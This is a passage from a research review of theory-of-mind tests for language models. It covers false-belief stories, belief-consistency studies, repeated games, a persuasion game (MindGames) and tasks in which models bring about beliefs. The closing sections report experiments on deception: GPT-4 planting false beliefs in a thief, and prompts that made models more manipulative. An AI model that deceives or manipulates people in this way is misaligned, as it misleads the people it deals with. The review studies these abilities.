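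This result is some of the best evidence that the content of a belief matters. The sentence about recognizing the label also mentions Anna's mind, in nearly the same words, but produces only about a tenth of the gain. The successful sentence also attributes knowledge to her, not ignorance, so GPT-4 would have kept answering "jam" if mental-state words simply made it assume a false belief. GPT-4 can evidently work out Anna's taste from what she knows, but it doesn't infer that she has this knowledge. The same change raised GPT-3.5 only from 22.1% to 54.3%, barely above chance.

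De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because recent models may have seen the originals in training. They tested four reasoning models on the new stories and also ran Claude with its thinking turned off. Each story has two questions, and each response earns one point, half a point or nothing, depending on whether the answer and the explanation are both right.

| Story | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
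|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A see-through shoebox has a misleading label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Jake can't read the road sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A friend tells Jake to ignore the label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jake wrote the misleading label himself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lin moves a flower from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
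| Lin phones Adu about moving the flower | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

The models failed almost completely on two stories. In both, Adu leaves a flower somewhere, and Lin moves it while he is away. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so the intended answer is its new location, but nearly every model answered that he would look in the old one. In its reasoning about the story with the chest, Claude labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and did not take into account that Adu would see the flower on the suitcase.

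De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulty picturing a scene. The phone call story gives this explanation some support. It also looks like the Sally-Anne task, but all the models correctly credited Adu with knowing about the move once the story said Lin had told him. They had trouble when they had to infer knowledge from what a character could see, as with Anna's ice cream. But Claude's own description of the task suggests that its familiar form also played a part, and both explanations can be true.

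The two stories may also be less clear than the researchers intended. They state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he will "look for" the flower, which suggests he hasn't seen it yet. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers for comparison. Pi and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people also did relatively poorly on a transparent-container story, so some people might well choose the chest.

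Claude scored three points higher with thinking than without. It did better on four of the seven stories and the same on the other three. The sample is very small, though, and if thinking made no difference, all four of those stories would still favor it by luck about one time in sixteen. Claude was perfect on the standard Sally-Anne stories with or without thinking. On a test with longer chains of beliefs, it got 100% with thinking and 92% without.

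De Haan and colleagues conclude from these results that reasoning makes models more robust rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. As evidence that the ability was already there, they describe a test in which Jake put toys in a shoebox and labeled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, answering without thinking, first said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when they asked why. But Claude began its correction with "You're right to question this!" and may have taken the question as a sign that it had made a mistake. Asking "why?" after correct answers would show how often it changes those too.

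Their conclusion is plausible, and it fits the evidence that prompts can bring out correct predictions without training. But the nearly perfect false-belief scores of o1-preview and o3-mini may not show robustness, because a model can also become very reliable on one kind of story by more strongly favoring the answer that is usually right for it. Only true-belief controls can distinguish the two.

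### Consistency between two settings

Another way to detect a cue is to change a problem's setting but keep its logic. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, using the same version of GPT-4o as Gu and colleagues.

In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt describes what is really in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open. He should choose the box unless he believes it contains only fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

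Because the prompt states Jason's beliefs, the model only has to use them, as it does with a correct belief reminder. A model that always chose the box would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full rule better than they matched this shortcut, so it used the stated beliefs at least some of the time.

The second setting is a film festival with one screening in 5 minutes and another in 90. Film genres replace the fruit, and every situation has an exact counterpart in the first setting. A model that applied one general understanding of beliefs and desires to both settings should make matching predictions. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, so one set accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other.

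The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer the character's beliefs from his actions and preferences. These inferences agreed much better across the two settings, with a correlation of 0.78. GPT-4o's ability to infer beliefs thus seems to carry over to a new setting better than its ability to use them, which fits the gap on SimpleToM. Its inferences of desires hardly carried over, with a correlation of 0.18.

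Muchovej and colleagues also fed the mental states that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction task. If GPT-4o infers that Jason walked to the basket because he thought the box held only oranges, it should also predict that somebody with that belief and Jason's tastes would walk to the basket. It often failed to do this in both settings. They conclude that GPT-4o has no theory of mind in the sense of a single causal model that links mental states to actions.

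That conclusion is stronger than the evidence from the two settings. Waiting 85 more minutes for a film is a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with a rule-based model of human judgment instead of with people's answers, so we don't know how well people's predictions would match. GPT-4o's failure to predict an action from the beliefs it had used to explain that action is stronger evidence, because that comparison stays within one setting and needs no human standard.

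GPT-4o also answered without reasoning first and without any instruction to consider beliefs, so the study describes its default behavior. Repeating the study with the directed prompt would help show what that prompt does. If the prompt leads GPT-4o to use beliefs in general, the model's predictions should become more consistent across the two settings and fit its explanations better. If the prompt only makes the model assume ignorance, it should help very little, because the task already states what Jason believes.

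## Using inferred beliefs in the model's own choices

Predicting what Mary will do is a spectator's task. An assistant that has to help her must also choose an action of its own. It has to weigh what she might believe, predict how she would respond to each action open to it, and compare the outcomes in light of its goal. The expected value of an action $a$ is

$$EV(a) = \sum_b P(b) \sum_r P(r \mid b, a)\, U(a, r)$$

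Here $b$ is a belief the other person might hold, $r$ is a response they might make, and $U$ is how good the result is by the chooser's own standard. The best action has the highest expected value.

SimpleToM's mental-state question tests whether a model can infer what Mary believes, $P(b)$. Its behavior question tests whether the model can predict how she will respond given that belief, $P(r \mid b, a)$, but only for one action, where the model says nothing to her. Neither question tests whether a model can compare several actions and pick one.

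### Whether to warn Mary

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that Mary doesn't know about the mold. Interrupting her with a warning does 1 unit of harm, and letting her buy the chips does 10. Suppose also that she won't buy them if she knows about the mold, whether she finds out herself or the assistant tells her.

| Predicted chance that an unaware shopper buys | Expected cost of silence | Cost of a warning | Better choice |
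|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.55 | 1 | Warn |
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.475 | 1 | Stay silent |

The assistant is equally sure in both rows that Mary doesn't know. In the second, it fails to help her because it predicts that she will act as if she knew, which is the usual mistake on SimpleToM.

However, a model can answer the behavior question wrongly and still make the right choice. With these numbers, the assistant should warn Mary if it thinks the chance that she will buy is above about 10.5%. A model that put the chance at 30% would answer that she will report the mold, but would still be right to warn her. If the penalty for a warning were 5, the threshold would rise to about 53%, and the assistant would stay silent because of the same mistaken prediction. SimpleToM scores therefore don't measure how often a model would fail to help.

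Somebody who wants to mislead Mary can use the same calculation. A shopkeeper who cares only about the profit of 2 on each can expects to earn 0.95 × 0.90 × 2 = 1.71 by keeping quiet and nothing by telling her. He differs from the helpful assistant only in $U$, since he has the same beliefs about Mary and makes the same predictions.

### Predicting a partner without responding to him

The action-choice task by Zhou and colleagues was an early test of how models use inferred beliefs in their own choices, but the model made only one choice. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had models make a hundred choices in a row to test functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. In the simplest experiment, a model plays rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

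The researchers measured regret, the points a player loses by not making the best response. If $r_t^*$ is what the best strategy would earn in round $t$ and $r_t$ is what the player earned, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

A perfect player has a regret of 0, and a random player has a regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict its partner's moves, then calculated the regret it would have had if it had played the best response to its own predictions.

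| Player | Partner's moves predicted, % | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B predicted "rock" almost every time, but then chose its own moves as if it had not made that prediction. The models often chose the three moves about equally often, which is the textbook strategy for rock-paper-scissors. No opponent can exploit this strategy, but against someone who always plays rock, it wins no more often than it loses. The models may have played worse because they were familiar with the game.

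Riemer and colleagues then gave Llama-3 70B more help and also tested it on two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players prefer different options, but both would rather choose the same one than choose differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The table gives regret per round against partners who never change their move. Payoffs differ between games, so regrets are comparable only within a column.

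| Help given to Llama-3 70B | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning, with three solved examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Partner's actual next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Next move, and an instruction to maximize reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| *Simple learning program* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

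Telling the model its partner's next move is like giving it a belief reminder that is always correct. The model only has to choose its own move based on that prediction, yet it still does worse than a program that starts with no information about the payoffs or the partner. Step-by-step reasoning halves the regret in rock, paper, scissors but nearly doubles it in the Battle of the Sexes.

Another result shows that the model wasn't working out expected values, which requires knowing the payoffs. When the researchers deleted the payoff table from the prompt but kept the next move and the instruction, regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 0.77 to 0.24. Riemer and colleagues conclude that long prompts cause much of the difficulty, so these scores probably understate what the model could do with a short, clear description of one choice.

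### A reasoning model that adapts, sometimes

Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Against partners who never changed their move, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was only 0.07, about the same as the learning program's. But it correctly predicted just 63.7% of the partner's moves, and its regret would have been 0.54 if it had followed those predictions. This reverses the usual gap, because the model chose well without reliably predicting its partner's moves.

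Its success didn't extend to every partner. The researchers also used tit-for-tat partners, who respond to the model's own earlier moves.

| Game | Regret, fixed partner | Regret, tit-for-tat partner | Tit-for-tat partner's moves predicted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.07 | 0.91 | 38.6 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.13 | 0.05 | 94.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.12 | 4.79 | 88.9 |

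In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model predicted most of the tit-for-tat partner's moves but still chose its own very badly. A fixed partner's response $r$ doesn't depend on the model's action $a$, so the model only has to detect a pattern. A tit-for-tat partner returns each betrayal, so the model has to account for that before it moves.

One explanation is that the model recognized the game. Betrayal is the standard answer to a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and also the best reply to a partner who never changes. The researchers used the familiar names for each game's moves, which would have made the game easy to recognize. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both scores. If it is right, part of the model's success came from knowing the game. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Riemer and colleagues didn't test the Qwen model this one was made from.

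### Persuading somebody whose preferences are hidden

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which winning depends on tracking beliefs, unlike in rock, paper, scissors. A persuader chats with a target who has to choose among three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target also has its own likes and dislikes.

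In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target dislikes fast development, so it switches to A if it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up. But B also slows development and raises public trust, which the target likes, so if the persuader mentions this as well, the target chooses B. In all the games, telling the target two particular facts wins it over, and telling it everything makes it choose something else.

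The target is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the information it has. It answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information and ignores rhetoric. The persuader can send eight messages and can't state false information.

In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, it has to ask. A persuader who discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

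$$\frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ possible sequences of disclosures, $7^n$ avoid the two facts that spoil the game. The other two terms remove the sequences that miss at least one of the two winning facts. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

The researchers compared 124 people with several models, playing about 200 games in each condition. People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did no better than chance when preferences were hidden. (The paper's figures for its hidden score disagree. One comparison implies 10% and another 18%.)

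Reasoning training made a large difference in the revealed condition. DeepSeek-R1 won around 70% of those games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. The ordinary models did poorly even though they also reasoned step by step, since the prompt let every model plan each message in writing. In the hidden condition, all the models did about equally badly. Reasoning training seems to help a model plan with preferences and knowledge it has been given, but not to find them out.

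### Knowing when to ask

We can also use the calculation about Mary to work out what a question is worth. Suppose the assistant could ask her whether she has looked inside the can, and then warn her only if she hasn't. If it is 95% sure that she hasn't, the answer would save it a needless warning one time in twenty, so the question is worth at most 0.05. If it were only 50% sure, the question would be worth 0.5. In MindGames, the persuader starts with almost no idea of the target's preferences, and a question uses one of its eight messages, so asking first is clearly better.

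People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, whereas no model did so in more than 23%. On average, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, and people disclosed 0.5 in theirs. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models' success rates hardly changed with the number of messages.

One of o1-preview's winning games shows how it could succeed without knowing what the target wanted. It argued for proposal A from the start, and in its fifth message it wrote "I understand that public trust is important to you." The target had expressed no such view and disliked public trust. By then, the facts o1-preview had disclosed had persuaded the target. In its seventh message, o1-preview asked what the target cared about.

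Moore and colleagues changed the hidden condition in several ways to find out what was missing.

| Version of the hidden condition | Effect on o1-preview |
|---|---|
| A hint that it may want to ask about preferences | More questions, but no clear gain in success |
| A complete winning game as an example | Success rises from about 20% to 60% |
| A menu that offers only asking or disclosing | Success rises to 80% |

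With the menu, o1-preview does as well as when the researchers show it the preferences. It could evidently ask useful questions and use the answers, but it didn't treat asking as an option by default. GPT-4o similarly failed to consider what Emily's neighbor knew until a prompt mentioned awareness.

However, each variant had only 20 games, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Two features of the setup could also raise the score without o1-preview understanding the target's mind any better. The example game shows how few facts a winner discloses, and the menu may have stopped the model from packing several facts into one persuasive paragraph. Since the hint led to more questions without clearly raising success, withholding facts may matter as much as asking questions.

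In some variants, the ordinary models got the information they needed but couldn't plan with it. They asked the necessary questions in up to 100% of games but won no more often than before. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu.

### A newer model, and human targets

Moore and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), then replaced the program that played the target with people. In one experiment, the human targets acted out preferences they were given, and in another they used their own, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

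| Target | Persuader | Preferences hidden | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34 | 35 |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| Person with own preferences | People | 37 | 54 |
| Person with own preferences | o3 | 43 | 94 |

Against the program, o3 has the same weakness as o1-preview, but a lack of questions doesn't explain it as well. It asked 4.7 questions per hidden game, not far below people's 6.1. It also disclosed 5.3 facts, twice as many as people did. By the formula above, five random disclosures would win 7.4% of the time, so o3 chose its facts no better than chance. It may have asked its questions only after disclosing a fact that spoiled the game, which a persuader can't take back. Recording whether each disclosure came before or after the relevant answer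 would test this.

With human targets, o3 does well even when it can't see their preferences. Most of this success can't have come from careful planning around the targets' beliefs. When the researchers checked which proposal the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations, o3's success in the hidden games with assigned preferences fell from 51% to 2%, and the human persuaders' success fell from 34% to 2%.

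Human targets differ from the program in several ways that make them easier to persuade. They volunteer what they want to know, so the persuader doesn't have to ask. When two proposals look equally good, the program keeps its earlier choice, but a person may go along with the persuader. People with their own preferences can also change them. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what a person valued, rather than what they knew, by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

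The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the experiment with people's own preferences, the researchers excluded more than half the games because the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. But the broad result is important for judging strategic use, because a model can change people's minds without working out what they think. Persuasive success alone is therefore poor evidence that a model uses inferred beliefs.

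Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies. The results from the hidden games fit this idea, but those from the revealed games are harder to reconcile with it. Preferences and missing facts varied from game to game, and only two of nine facts would win, so a 65% success rate requires some way of predicting how each disclosure would change the target's choice. The researchers also acknowledge more ordinary explanations, such as trouble planning over several steps or a poor fit with a target that breaks the normal rules of conversation.

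### Producing a belief instead of reporting it

MindGames has no matching set of questions about the same beliefs, so it can't show how much worse a model does when it has to act on beliefs than when it answers questions about them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, built a question version and an action version of each item. In the question version, a model reads a story and says where each character is and what each believes. In the action version, it receives those facts and beliefs as goals and must bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms.

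For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in the reception. A model can achieve this in three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she can't see it.

The table covers the 440 items that involve a false belief. A model passes an item only if it gets every part right.

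| | Question version, % passed | Action version, % passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | −2.7 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 | |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of these models at reporting the beliefs and the worst at bringing them about. GPT-5's average scores on the two tasks differ by 2.7 points, well within the margin of error. But it failed the action version of 27% of the items whose questions it got wrong and 18% of those whose questions it got right, so its ability to answer questions about a belief does little to predict whether it can bring that belief about.

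This looks much better than GPT-5's performance on SimpleToM's judgment questions, but the goals here state what Olivia should believe. As with an awareness-directed prompt, the model doesn't have to recognize on its own that beliefs matter. GPT-5 has to plan how Olivia will come to believe something, but it never has to work out what she will do as a result, because the characters only go where the model sends them.

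Slater and colleagues allowed the models up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at each step and never tested them without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's success depends on it. The human score is also a rough benchmark, because it comes from 40 online participants who had passed two practice items and used a drag-and-drop display, and only one participant tried each item.

### When the model may know the game

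Researchers also use richer games, especially Avalon, a board game of hidden loyalties. In the version described in *AVCORP* (2026), three good and two evil players choose teams for a series of quests and argue about whom to trust, until one side has won three quests. Evil players need to create false beliefs that good players need to see through. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out that researchers know every player's role, so they can check whether each accusation is correct.

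Results so far resemble those from simpler games. *InMind* (2025) used records of 30 Avalon games between people to test eleven models, most of which adapted poorly to individual players' strategies. DeepSeek-R1 was more promising, but this comparison is between different models, and a stronger model may also know more about Avalon. A player can follow good general advice, such as distrusting anyone who was on a failed quest, without inferring what a particular opponent believes. Win rates are even harder to interpret because they also depend on roles and teammates.

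Two newer designs would make it easier to tell these things apart. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) have two models independently try to settle on the same answer, and they vary what each model knows. This gives a model less chance to rely on stories or strategies from its training. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an agent has to influence another agent's beliefs over ten rounds. The study separately varies how far the agents model each other's minds and whether they cooperate or compete. A study that also turned reasoning on and off could show whether reasoning improves a model's understanding of its partner or only its play.

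### Ability and inclination

A model may fail to mislead someone because it can't, or because its training has made it reluctant. The formula represents ability through $P(b)$, $P(r \mid b, a)$ and the comparison of actions, and inclination through $U$. An experiment that records only what the model did doesn't show which of the two explains the failure.

Thilo Hagendorff's 2024 deception tests are an early example. In the simple ones, the model could protect something valuable by giving a thief a false belief about where it was, and GPT-4 chose to do so about 99% of the time. In a harder version, the other person expected a lie, so the model had to plan around that. GPT-4 succeeded in about 71% of these cases when it reasoned step by step, which Hagendorff found improved performance. He also found that prompts encouraging a manipulative attitude made models more deceptive. Reasoning presumably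 helped the model plan, whereas the manipulative prompts changed its goal. The tests now matter mainly for this distinction, because the scenarios are short and resemble familiar puzzles, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4.

MindGames raises the same problem less obviously. Its persuader wins by withholding facts that would lead the target to a better choice, so a model that tends to be open would lose. In the hidden games, o3 disclosed a lot, but its score there is more likely due to an inability to work out which facts to withhold than to a tendency to be open. In the revealed games, which had the same rules, it could see which facts mattered and withheld enough to win 65% of the time.

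In Slater and colleagues' test, the models produced true beliefs more reliably than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief item were about a sixth of those on a true-belief item. The researchers call this a positive sign for safety, but it is weak evidence, because people showed the same pattern and a false belief takes more planning, since the model has to control what a character doesn't see. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. The researchers gave the models no motive for producing these beliefs, so the scores don't indicate when a model would choose to deceive someone on its own.
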